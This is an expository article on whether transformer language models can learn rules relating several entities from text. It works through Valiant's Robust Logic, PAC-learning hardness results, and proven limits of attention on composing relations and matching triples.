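# Can transformer language models learn rules about several entities from text, and does the form of the input matter?

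## What is a relational rule, and what would it mean to learn one from text?

A relational rule is a statement that certain relations among people or things predict another relation, whoever or whatever those people or things are. Two examples are "If someone insults a person you like, you will take revenge on the offender" and "Your mother's brother is your uncle." Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their rules by learning to predict text. It is not yet known how well this works for rules about several entities, or whether text in another form would work better.

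Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives a small example. Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. Valiant writes this as a scene, the set of entities and relations that a stretch of text describes:

Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y) & Revenges(z, x), where x is Bob, y is Joe and z is Sue

The letters stand for the entities, and their order matters. In Insulted(x, y), x gives the insult and y receives it. Keeping track of which entity fills which role is called binding. Swapping the roles in "Bob insulted Joe" produces "Joe insulted Bob", which has the same words but no longer gives Sue, who likes Joe, a reason to go after Bob.

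Everything in the scene is a fact about these three people. The rule drops the names:

∀x ∀z [ ∃y (Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)) ⇒ Revenges(z, x) ]

In words, the rule is that for any x and z, if x insulted some y whom z likes, then z takes revenge on x. A model could store a million facts about who avenged whom and still lack the rule, because having the rule means being able to apply it to people the model has never read about.

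The arrow makes this a one-way claim, which leaves open what else might lead to revenge. Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is stricter, requiring a learned rule to be right, with high probability, both where revenge happens and where it does not. Valiant therefore replaces the arrow with an approximate equivalence and expands the left-hand side into a list of common grounds for revenge joined by OR, such as "x insulted someone z likes" or "x cheated z". Learning such a rule also requires negative examples, which are pairs of people between whom no revenge took place.

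### Arity, hops and distance

The arity of a relation is the number of entities it takes. Likes has arity 2 and "x gave y to z" has arity 3. A hop is one step in a chain of relations, so "the birthplace of Ann's husband" takes two, from Ann to her husband and from him to a place. The revenge rule contains no relation of arity above 2, yet finding out who will come after Bob takes two hops: from Bob to the person he insulted, and from that person to whoever likes him. "Who gave the book to Sue?" is the reverse case, a single hop over a relation of arity 3. (Relational complexity, a measure that *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) takes over from cognitive science, counts how many entities or values a reasoner must hold together to take one step.)

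The distance between related facts in a text is separate from the arity and the number of hops. A novelist can put the insult in chapter one and Sue's affection for Joe in chapter nine without changing either. Some relations have a long reach. Valiant's example is the remark that a story takes place in the Bronze Age, which bears on everything after it. Valiant also notes that the words linked by a relation like revenge often stand close together. Lengthening the text therefore tests something different from lengthening the chain or adding participants, and a model may pass one test and fail another.

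### What a transformer does with text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in widely used systems.

Attention then moves information between positions. At each position i, the model computes a query and compares it with a key at every position j up to that point. The better the match, the larger the weight wᵢⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. Position i then receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the content vⱼ at those positions. At the second "Joe" in the example, a suitable query can retrieve what the model has stored at the first "Joe", possibly including that Bob insulted him.

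Each attention weight depends on a pair of positions, but the revenge rule involves three people. A model has many layers, which may make up for this because later layers can compare information that earlier ones gathered. Each layer consists of an attention step followed by a small network that processes each position separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

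During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its queries, keys and everything else it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody gives the model a rule. A rule about revenge is useful in training only where it improves a prediction, as in "Bob insulted Joe. Sue likes Joe. So Sue took revenge on", where the right continuation is "Bob". But a model that repeats the first name in the passage would also get this right.

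A trained model writes one token at a time, adding each token to the text before running again. In chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps before the answer, and each step becomes input for the next pass. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but with enough intermediate steps a transformer can in theory simulate any computation. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) therefore tests models with and without these steps.

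### Three meanings of "learn"

The claim that transformers can learn relational rules could mean three different things, and people often argue for one and conclude another. It could mean that some setting of the parameters applies the rule correctly, or that training finds such a setting. It could also mean that the trained model applies the rule correctly to new names, new combinations and longer chains than the training text contained, which is called systematic generalisation.

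An older experiment shows how large the gap can be between representing a rule and learning it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested BERT, an early transformer, on short logic problems about one person. Each problem listed some facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and asked whether a further adjective followed. The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first applied the rules once. This model solved every problem up to ten steps deep, which shows that BERT can represent the reasoning these problems require.

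Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary BERT on problems from a random sample of 560,000. On unseen problems from the same sample, it scored between 95.5 and 99.9 percent, depending on the number of reasoning steps. When they tested it on problems generated by a second method, with the same vocabulary and logic, accuracy on six-step problems dropped to 57.3 percent. A model trained on the second method's problems and tested on the first's scored 53.0 percent at two steps, little better than chance. Training on both kinds of problems helped, but a slight change to one of the methods brought six-step accuracy back down to 55.2 percent. The model had picked up statistical regularities, such as that a conclusion is more likely to follow when a problem lists more rules. Since the logic never changed, a model that had learned to apply it would have done equally well on every version.

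These problems included the rules in the input, and every rule was about Alice alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn a rule about several people from examples. It does give a reason to be cautious about near-perfect test scores.

Altabaa and colleagues found similar gaps with 19 tasks and more recent methods. Their small transformers could not even fit the training data for parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to the training process rather than to any limit on what a transformer can represent. The models did well at matching brackets with limited nesting at the lengths used in training, but badly at greater lengths. The task closest to a relational chain was a repeated look-up, in which the result of one search supplies the key for the next. With one hop, the models learned the task and could handle inputs eight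 times longer than any in training. With two or three hops, they failed as the inputs grew, even when training and test inputs had the same length. Yet under most of the theories compared, all three versions count as easy, and one of those theories exactly describes what a simplified kind of transformer can represent.

None of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared predicted the whole pattern, and predictions of failure came true much more often than predictions of success. One would expect this if "easy" often means only that somebody has built a solution by hand. Results from small models also do not carry over reliably to large ones. With written reasoning switched off, none of five pretrained language models solved even the one-hop look-up at the largest size tested.

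### Facts in the prompt and facts from training

It also matters where a model finds its facts. With in-context reasoning, the user supplies the sentences about Bob, Joe and Sue in the prompt and asks what will happen, so the model can attend to those sentences. With out-of-context reasoning, the facts appeared only in the training data. For example, the insult was mentioned on one web page and Sue's liking for Joe on another, and a user asks who might hold a grudge against Bob without including either page in the prompt. The model then has to recover both facts from its parameters.

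The literature distinguishes in-context from out-of-context reasoning in two ways. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies relational reasoning in particular, distinguishes them by where the facts are, as above. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguishes them by whether the model writes out its reasoning steps. A model asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born reasons out of context in Evans's sense if it immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", but in context if it first writes "1989". By that standard, a model that reads both facts in its prompt and answers without writing any steps also reasons out of context. The location of the facts is the more useful criterion for relational rules, because writing out steps already has a name, chain of thought, and either kind of reasoning can occur with or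 without it.

The term goes back to Berglund and colleagues. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that they trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German, and the model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. Their paper, *Taken out of context* (2023), also reports that accuracy was consistently lower than when the prompt contained the instruction, and that this gap was larger for a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters than for one with 6.7 billion. Those models are now several generations old.

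### Why ordinary text is an awkward source

Prose states relations less explicitly than scenes do. A writer is less likely to write "Bob insulted Joe. Sue likes Joe" than "Bob called his flatmate a fraud. Sue had always been fond of him." The second version doesn't use the word "insult" and refers to Joe only as a flatmate, and "him" could be either man. If "him" means Bob, the rule does not apply. Valiant's scheme uses a separate program, an analyser, to decide which mentions refer to the same person.

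Writers also tend to leave out the obvious. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted words in about a trillion words of web text and found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". They also note that if A usually implies B, a writer who has stated A tends to omit B. Few writers would say "I paid for the book and then I owned it". So the more dependable a rule is, the less often text may state its condition and conclusion together. This probably affects rules about revenge less than rules about ownership, since people report interesting events even when they are predictable.

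Whether larger models overcome the bias depends on the test. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome some of the bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found less encouraging results for models that combine images and text. They estimated that only 0.1 percent of captions in one web-scale collection expressed a spatial relation shown in the picture. Neither more data nor bigger models produced the missing skill, but captions written for the purpose did. These studies leave open whether larger models overcome the bias for relations in running text, because colour is a property of one object and captions are a special kind of writing.

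The last difficulty is learning what is false, and it may be the worst one for a learner that needs negative examples. Pretraining text has no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and a false sentence looks just like a true one. Negation itself is common. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) reports that 22.6 to 29.9 percent of general English sentences contain one. But writers deny what somebody might have expected, so they don't list all the people who did not take revenge on Bob. A sentence like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is useful to a learner because it implies the rule it is an exception to.

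*Reading Between the Lines* (Michael, 2009) made this precise for simple attributes rather than relations. It represents an event, such as a bank robbery, as a string of ones and zeros that record whether the robber had a gun, whether the robbery succeeded, and so on. An author turns the event into a text, with a star wherever the text leaves something out. A star means "don't know", so a learner that reads it as "no" will learn things that are false.

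Michael proves that learning can still succeed if authors never state anything untrue. A rule that the texts almost never contradict is then almost always right about the events. The share of texts a rule may conflict with is the share of events it may get wrong multiplied by η, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as authors leave out more. To be wrong about at most 5 percent of events when η is 0.1, a rule may conflict with at most 0.5 percent of texts. When η is 0, there is no guarantee, and this could happen with revenge. If authors mention revenge only where it occurred, no text will contradict the rule that everybody takes revenge on everybody.

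Valiant's paper begins with the "Basic Question" of what designers should provide so that a system can process interactions among possibly distant parts of a text with a reasonable amount of computation. Current language models apply attention to the text as written, and the computation required includes a term that grows with the square of the text's length. Valiant proposes stating the relations explicitly in the input before learning begins.

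## Why are such rules hard for any method to learn?

By the late 1980s, theorists had found a reason, unrelated to transformers, that rules about several entities are hard to learn. Their results use the definition of learning that *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced, now called PAC learning.

Suppose an unknown rule c labels examples as positive or negative, and the examples arrive at random from some distribution D. A learner sees a number of labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with c on a fresh example from D:

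error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D

A class of rules is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if a single algorithm can learn every rule in the class under every distribution D of examples. For any ε and δ above zero, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably"), output a hypothesis with error at most ε (the "approximately"). The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ) in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The training and test examples must come from the same D.

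### Two objects are enough

Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, asked whether rules about scenes are learnable in this sense. Each scene contains objects with attributes, such as colour and shape, and relations between pairs of objects, such as one being on top of another. A concept has the form "there exist distinct objects x, y, … that meet all of these conditions", and a scene is a positive example if it contains such objects. The classic example is an arch, in which two blocks stand apart and a third rests on both.

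With one object per scene, a learner can easily find a concept that fits a sample. It lists the attributes that all the positive examples share and checks that no negative example has all of them. With two objects per scene, this no longer works, because the learner doesn't know which of the two is x. There are 2²⁹ ways, more than 500 million, to match up the objects across thirty positive scenes.

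Haussler proved that deciding whether any concept fits a given sample is NP-complete, even when every scene has exactly two objects, every attribute is yes-or-no, and there are no relations between the objects. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve them all, and nobody has found one, so there is almost certainly no fast general method for this problem.

Haussler's proof turns a logic puzzle called SAT into a set of scenes. Solving SAT means setting variables v₁, …, vₙ to true or false so that every clause, such as "v₁ or not-v₂", is true. Haussler gives the objects two attributes per variable, one for vᵢ and one for not-vᵢ. For each variable there is a positive scene in which one object lacks only the first attribute and the other lacks only the second. A concept that required x to have both would fit neither object, so it can require at most one. For each clause there is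 a negative scene in which both objects lack exactly the attributes that the clause mentions. To exclude that scene, the concept must require at least one of them. Two more positive scenes rule out concepts that would fit the other scenes without solving the puzzle. Any concept that fits the whole sample therefore gives a solution, so a fast method for finding such concepts would also solve SAT quickly.

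The concepts in this proof describe a single object. All the difficulty comes from not knowing which object in each scene it is.

Haussler showed that even though PAC learning tolerates some error, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn these concepts unless RP = NP, which would mean that an algorithm allowed to flip coins could solve every problem in NP quickly. Almost nobody believes this. The result applies only to learners whose hypothesis is itself a "there exist" conjunction. Haussler left open whether a learner with a different kind of hypothesis could succeed, and a transformer's parameters can represent many other kinds. *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation* (Valiant, 1998) mentions precedents in classes of Boolean functions that are NP-complete to learn in their own minimal form but learnable in polynomial time when the hypothesis may be a weighted sum with a threshold.

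### The shortage is of computation, not of examples

The number of examples needed is modest. For scenes with up to p objects, n attributes and n relations, Haussler showed that

m = (16s/ε) log₂(64ep⁶n/ε)

random scenes are enough to make it very likely that any concept with s conditions that fits all of them has error below ε (e is Euler's number). For four conditions, three objects, 1,000 attributes, 1,000 relations and an error of 5 percent, this comes to about 40,000 scenes. With a million attributes and a million relations it rises only to about 53,000. If the data contain some noise, the learner may have to accept a concept that misclassifies a few of the training scenes. Haussler's bound for concepts that get up to 2.5 percent of them wrong is about six times as large, roughly 243,000 scenes in the first example, but it grows just as slowly with the number of attributes and relations.

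A learner that can ask questions avoids the search. In Haussler's version, it proposes a concept and asks a teacher whether every scene that fits it is a positive example. Its first hypothesis is the full description of one positive scene. It then takes another positive scene, matches the objects to those in the hypothesis, keeps only what the scene and the hypothesis have in common, and asks the teacher about the result. It tries different matches until the teacher says yes, then moves on to the next scene and never has to revisit that match.

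A scene with p objects can be lined up in p! ways, which is 6 for three objects and 3.6 million for ten, so the method is efficient only for a small, fixed number of objects. It also requires the teacher to be right every time.

A similar result holds for database queries, which have the same "there exist" form. *On the non-efficient PAC learnability of conjunctive queries* (2022) proves that these queries cannot be learned efficiently from examples alone, but can be if the learner can also construct an example and ask for its label. This kind of question is closely related to Haussler's, which, according to *Conjunctive Queries* (2020), amounts to building the scene that a hypothesis describes and asking for its label.

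A model trained on a fixed collection of text has no such teacher to tell it whether Sue would still have gone after Bob if she had disliked Joe.

### Robust Logic

Valiant's *Robust logics* (2000) also avoids the search, but by restricting the rules and using more informative labels. Valiant aimed for a logic in which every statement is learnable, with polynomial bounds on the resources needed for both learning and deduction, and on their accuracy.

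Under the restriction, rules may use only expressions that match a fixed list of templates, which Valiant calls schemas. One schema is ∃y B(x, y) & C(z, y), where B and C can be any binary relations. Setting B to Insulted and C to Likes gives the left-hand side of the revenge rule. With 1,000 binary relations, this schema yields a million expressions, which a computer can go through. Haussler's hard samples, by contrast, can require conjunctions whose length matches the number of variables in the SAT puzzle.

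Haussler's labels apply to a whole scene and don't identify which objects made it positive, whereas in Robust Logic a label can apply to each assignment of entities to roles. The scene with Bob, Joe and Sue contains six ordered pairs of different people, and Revenges is true of one pair (Sue, Bob) and false of the other five. This scene therefore supplies six examples, and in each the learner knows who x and z are. Where nearly all pairs are negative, Valiant suggested in the 1998 paper that the learner could use only a sample of them. The learner still needs a source of labels, and text supplies few negative ones because writers rarely mention who did not take revenge.

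Only y remains unknown, and Robust Logic gives each expression its own "there exists y". The learner can then record whether an expression is true of x and z as a one or a zero, without keeping track of which entity y was. If a rule requires the same y to meet three conditions, all three must be in one expression, which requires a larger schema.

The remaining task is to find which few of a million yes-or-no features, combined with OR, predict revenge. Existing algorithms handle this well. Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies weights up or down after each mistake, needs at most c·j·log₂n examples, where j is the number of relevant features, n is the total number of features and c is a small constant. For three grounds for revenge among a million candidates, j·log₂n is about 60.

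The learned rule is an approximate equivalence, so it must cover more cases than an implication would. Valiant therefore also replaces Insulted with a more general relation, DoesBadTo.

### How errors add up

The name includes the word "logic" because the learned rules can be chained. Suppose one rule predicts that Sue will take revenge on Bob, and another predicts that people avoid those who have taken revenge on them. If each rule is right in 90 percent of scenes, each fails in 10 out of 100. Even if the two rules never fail in the same scene, both hold in 80 scenes, and in those the conclusion that Bob will avoid Sue is correct.

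Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, give a general bound. If several rules together imply a conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most the sum of the rules' error probabilities. For example, a conclusion that follows from two rules, each correct 90 percent of the time, is correct at least 80 percent of the time, or at least 81 percent if the rules' errors are independent.

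The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as the number of rules grows. With seven rules that are each 90 percent accurate, it is only 30 percent, and with ten it is zero. Ten rules that are each 99 percent accurate still give a guarantee of 90 percent, but by Haussler's formula each one needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples as a rule with 90 percent accuracy. In *Knowledge Infusion*, Valiant (2008) describes this trade-off as being able to bound errors by the inverse of the effort put into learning.

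The addition is valid only if all the rules are accurate on the same distribution of scenes. Chaining makes this doubtful, because the first rule adds a predicted fact to the scene, and the second rule is then applied to a scene that no text described. A rule that is accurate for reported acts of revenge may be less accurate for predicted ones. Valiant's soundness argument assumes that the rules continue to hold as the scene changes. The 1998 paper proposes training each rule on the output of the earlier ones as a partial remedy. Later rules then learn from the same kind of imperfect facts they will receive in use, so errors do not necessarily carry through.

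Even without chaining, a large collection of accurate rules makes many mistakes. If a system has 100,000 rules and each is wrong about 1 percent of scenes, the system gives an average of 1,000 wrong answers per scene. Valiant proposed using past cases to learn which rules should override others.

### The cost of listing every combination

Robust Logic requires a truth value for each relation on every combination of entities. Valiant calculates that in a text of N tokens, a relation of arity r can require Nʳ Boolean variables, one for each way of filling its roles. With N = 1,000, a binary relation can need a million variables and a relation of arity 3 a billion. With N = 100,000, a binary relation can need ten billion. Although learning takes time polynomial in the number of variables, it is impractical when there are too many variables to write down.

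The 1998 design kept the table small by limiting the system's working memory to about ten objects, so a binary relation had 100 combinations and a ternary one had 1,000. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects a relation takes, but it stays manageable with ten objects in memory and only a few per relation. This limit is hard to apply to a novel because it requires first choosing the right ten objects.

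Valiant's 2026 recoding instead attaches relations to individual tokens, which avoids the table and turns the left-hand side of a rule into a k-DNF. A k-DNF is an OR of ANDs in which each AND joins at most k conditions. For example, "(x insulted y AND z likes y) OR x cheated z" is a 2-DNF.

A simple algorithm can learn the rule. It first lists every AND of at most two conditions, here a, b, c, a & b, a & c and b & c, and joins them with OR. It then goes through the negative examples and deletes any AND that is true in one of them. It deletes a when it reaches a story in which x insulted y, z does not like y, nobody cheated and no revenge followed. It deletes b when it reaches a story in which z likes y but x did nothing wrong. This leaves c, a & b, a & c and b & c. The last two are true only when c is true, so the result is equivalent to the correct rule. The algorithm never deletes a correct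 AND, because every example in which one is true is positive.

The drawback is that the list has roughly nᵏ entries for n conditions. With 1,000 conditions, there are about half a million ANDs of two conditions and about 41 billion of four. The length is polynomial in n for any fixed k, which is why theorists count k-DNF as learnable. But it is exponential in k, and so is every known method that works for the hardest formulas and distributions. The revenge rule needs k = 4 in Valiant's recoding, and merging it with another rule can raise k further. Belle and Juba note that current evidence suggests learning is intractable without any limit on k.

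These rules may be much easier to learn from natural text than in the worst case. If related words are never more than M tokens apart, Valiant estimates that the number of ANDs is closer to Mᵏ than to Nᵏ. For k = 4, that is about 6 million when M is 50, compared with a trillion when N is 1,000. Nobody has measured which k-DNFs real text would require.

### Parity and gradient training

Transformers don't use the deletion algorithm. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that depend on average errors over batches of examples. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, defined a class of learners that receive only estimates of probabilities over all examples and never examine individual ones. Valiant places deep learning in this class.

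The standard hard problem for such learners is parity, in which the label depends on whether an odd or even number of k hidden bits, out of n, are ones. When the bits are random, no set other than those k bits is correlated with the label, even if it is missing only one of them. The learner therefore gets no information from averages until it tests exactly the right set. With n = 100 and k = 4, there are 3.9 million sets to test, and the required training time grows exponentially in k. Valiant cites Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) as finding that ordinary deep-network training performs about as well as this limit allows.

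Parity is PAC learnable. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives an equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve the equations in polynomial time for any k. But this does not show that gradient descent will also learn parity efficiently.

Relational rules are probably easier for gradient descent to learn than parity, because part of a rule already helps predict the outcome. Someone who has insulted anybody is more likely to be a target of revenge, so a model can learn this clue first and refine it later. But it may also get stuck there. A model that has learned only "people who insult others suffer for it" will be right often enough to look competent, much like the BERT model that relied on the number of rules in each problem.

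Valiant uses the k-DNF only to show that a suitable function belongs to a learnable class, and does not assume that a trained network will find that formula. The negative results are also limited, because Haussler's theorem concerns the hardest possible samples. Heuristic programs of the time appeared to work well in practice, and ordinary stories may be very different from samples that encode a SAT problem.

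Even successful PAC learning would not guarantee systematic generalisation, because it bounds only the average error on the training distribution. A hypothesis with 1 percent error could be wrong about every story that contains an unfamiliar name, if such stories make up at most 1 percent of that distribution.

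## Can attention compare three or more entities at once?

The obstacles described so far apply to learners of any kind. A transformer may face another, because attention compares positions only in pairs. Wider layers, more layers or written intermediate steps can make up for this. For some simple tasks, theorists have worked out roughly how much of each a transformer needs.

### Matching pairs and matching triples

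Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, turned the problem into arithmetic. A model reads N whole numbers. In pair-matching, it must mark every number that forms a multiple of some given M when added to another number in the list. In triple-matching, it must mark every number that does so when added to two others. (The definitions allow a number to count more than once, which makes no difference in the example below.)

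Take the list 3, 5, 12, 17, 9, with M = 20. In pair-matching, the model should mark 3 and 17, which add up to 20. In triple-matching, it should mark 3, 5 and 12, which also add up to 20. The 9 isn't part of any matching pair or triple.

A single attention head can do pair-matching on lists of any length, with queries and keys that are only three numbers long, as long as their precision grows with the logarithm of M. It treats each number x as an angle a = 2πx/M. Two numbers add up to a multiple of M exactly when their angles add up to full turns, and the cosine of the sum is then at its maximum of 1. By a school formula,

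cos(aᵢ + aⱼ) = cos aᵢ cos aⱼ − sin aᵢ sin aⱼ

Each term multiplies a value the model can compute at position i by one it can compute at position j, which is how attention scores a query against a key. The third entry is for a blank token, which receives the attention when nothing matches.

For three numbers, the same formula produces products of three factors, and an ordinary attention score has no place for the third. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer can do triple-matching only if

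m · p · H is at least about N / log log N

where m is the length of the queries and keys, p is the number of bits per number and H is the number of heads. The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the list.

In their proof, Alice knows one half of the list and Bob knows the other. They can compute the layer's output together if Alice sends Bob, for each head, her half's share of the weighted average and of the total weight. For some lists, the correct answer reveals whether a set known only to Alice overlaps with a set known only to Bob. Finding this out reliably requires about as many bits of communication as there are possible members of the sets. Alice's message is too short for this if the layer is small.

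This proof does not depend on the 3SUM hypothesis, although the tasks are similar. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve it in substantially less than n² steps. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Any argument that used the hypothesis to show that comparing triples is slow would now fail. Sanford and colleagues' theorem still holds, and it limits the size of a layer, not its running time.

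*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute an ordinary transformer's output much faster than the obvious method. That hypothesis concerns SAT, and the new algorithm does not affect it.

### Using one fact to look up another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a task closer to language. A prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and professions ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. This is function composition, f(g(x)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. One layer has trouble with it because the query for the profession must contain "Helen", but the layer forms all its queries before it has retrieved anything.

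Peng and colleagues proved that a layer with H heads, d dimensions per head and p-bit numbers must sometimes answer incorrectly when

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where n is the number of people. The right-hand side is the number of bits in a complete table of professions, if there are as many possible professions as people. The left-hand side is the number of bits that can reach the answer's position from the part of the prompt that contains this table.

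For a large layer, with 96 heads of 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the theorem applies only when there are more than about 14,000 people. At 28,000 people, it guarantees errors on at least 17 percent of questions, averaged over random tables. This lower bound on the error rate never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

These proofs count bits, but greater precision doesn't remove the limit. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with infinitely precise numbers, a single layer that composes functions or matches triples needs more dimensions, more heads or a larger output network as the input grows. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves that one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text forward, also has to be wide to compose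 functions.

The revenge rule is harder than the question about John's mother because John has one mother, while Bob may have insulted many people and Sue may like many. Kozachinskiy and colleagues call the general task binary relation composition. Given a table for each of two relations, the model must decide for every x and z whether some y connects them. The left-hand side of the revenge rule is this task with Insulted and Likes as the relations. A single layer of limited size cannot do this either. Two layers are enough for function composition. Kozachinskiy and colleagues saw no apparent way to do relation composition with any fixed number of layers, but they did not prove it impossible.

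Their version of the task demands much more than a reader's question would. It has one token for every pair of people, so 1,000 people take a million tokens, and the model must give all million answers at once. To answer a reader who asks only who might retaliate against Bob, a model could use one layer to collect the people Bob insulted and another to find anyone who likes one of them. Sanford and colleagues showed that one head can average the contents of any q chosen positions if its queries and keys have a length roughly proportional to q. Two layers of moderate width may therefore be enough if Bob insulted only a few people.

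### What changes with more layers

Peng and colleagues call function composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture", but later acknowledge that their bounds do not hold for more than one layer. They also note that the same proof applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. That token is not "Einstein", so a single layer cannot form the right query there. With two layers, the model can first fetch the name and then the birthplace. Language models routinely answer such questions, so proving that a single layer cannot do a task does not show that language models cannot do it.

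A second layer also makes triple-matching easy on the lists that Sanford and colleagues used in their proof. The first number in those lists is always zero, and the task is only to decide whether it belongs to a triple. The first layer can match pairs among the other numbers, and the second can check whether any pairs matched.

Sanford and colleagues conjectured that, even with more layers, a transformer can match triples in unrestricted lists only if its width, depth or precision grows as some power of N. Their heuristic argument is that after D layers, a position can have information about at most m·p·H·D of the numbers. If this is far below √N, probably no position has information about two members of a triple hidden at random in the list, so none can be used to find the third.

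Even if the conjecture is true, this argument rules nothing out at practical sizes. In a model with 96 layers like the large one above, m·p·H·D is about 19 million, and √N does not reach that until the list contains hundreds of trillions of numbers. The best general solution that Sanford and colleagues found needs a much larger model, with m·D around N², because it checks a batch of pairs in each layer. Neither argument settles whether models in the wide range of sizes between these two can do the task.

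They did prove a limit for any number of layers on a related task. Each token represents a person and lists everyone that person insulted. The attention weight between two people may also depend on whether either insulted the other. The model must mark everyone in a ring of three, where x insulted y, y insulted z and z insulted x. To do this, m·p·H·D must be at least proportional to N/log²N. A single head that attends to two people at once can do the task with queries and keys of length one. But for the large model above, the bound would probably matter only with billions of people.

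Long chains raise a separate difficulty. Peng and colleagues note that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can be simulated using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. A widely believed but unproved conjecture (L ≠ NL) implies that this is too little memory to decide, in every case, whether some series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If it is correct, no such transformer can answer all of these questions in a single pass. Again, the result applies only above some unknown size, and it does not affect chains shorter than about log N.

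A model can also take a second step by writing intermediate tokens. Once it has written "John's mother is Helen", the next pass can use "Helen" in its query, so even one layer can follow a chain one hop at a time. Peng and colleagues proved that, for very long chains, the number of written steps a single layer needs is at least a small constant times √(n/(Hdp)). For the large layer above and a million people, this square root is only about 2.

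The arrangement of the input matters too. Sanford and colleagues showed that if a number's two partners are always next to each other, two layers can do triple-matching with queries and keys of length three, because the first layer adds neighbours and the second matches pairs. If all three numbers are within K places of one another, one layer is enough, provided its width grows with K log N.

Sanford and colleagues expect most triples in language to be of these easier kinds. A subject, verb and object usually stand close together, and a model can join two of them before adding the third. The insult in chapter one and the affection in chapter nine lack these advantages. Text that placed the two facts side by side, or a token that stated one beside the other, could reduce a comparison of three things to a comparison of two. This is a reason in principle to expect the form of the input to matter,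 whatever models learn in training.

### Attention that works with triples

The most direct remedy is to score triples of positions. In the third-order attention that Sanford and colleagues defined, each position i assigns a weight to every pair of positions j and k. One such head can match triples using queries and keys of length five. The number of scores grows with the cube of the text's length, so a text of 10,000 tokens requires a trillion scores instead of the 100 million in standard attention. They introduced it as a theoretical device, not a practical design.

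Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, had already taken another route. An ordinary transformer keeps one state, a list of numbers, for each token. If the token is "Ann", its state must record both that Ann is a mother and whose mother she is. The Edge Transformer instead keeps a state xᵢⱼ for every ordered pair, so there is a separate place for the relation between Ann and Beth. Its triangular attention updates each pair by way of every possible third entity l:

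update to xᵢⱼ = Σₗ αᵢₗⱼ (V₁xᵢₗ ⊙ V₂xₗⱼ)

A final matrix, omitted here, then transforms the sum. V₁ and V₂ are matrices of learned parameters, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weight αᵢₗⱼ comes from a query based on xᵢₗ and a key based on xₗⱼ. Suppose the states for (Ann, Beth) and (Beth, Carl) both represent "mother of". The update for (Ann, Carl) can then combine them into "grandmother of". Both states have the same l, so they refer to the same Beth.

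Bergen and colleagues tested this on family puzzles, training the model on chains of two and three relations and testing it on chains of up to ten. On chains of ten, its accuracy was 58 percent. When they built each contribution from xᵢₗ alone, leaving out the second half of the triangle, accuracy fell to 31 percent. This suggests that the triangle helped, and not just the extra states. But the puzzles came as labelled graphs, so the model did not have to extract the relations from sentences.

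The time and memory required grow with the cube of the number of entities, and graphics processors in 2021 could handle about a hundred. Bergen and colleagues suggested creating states only for the most important parts of a text, such as names and the main nouns. A very similar mechanism has been successful outside language in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

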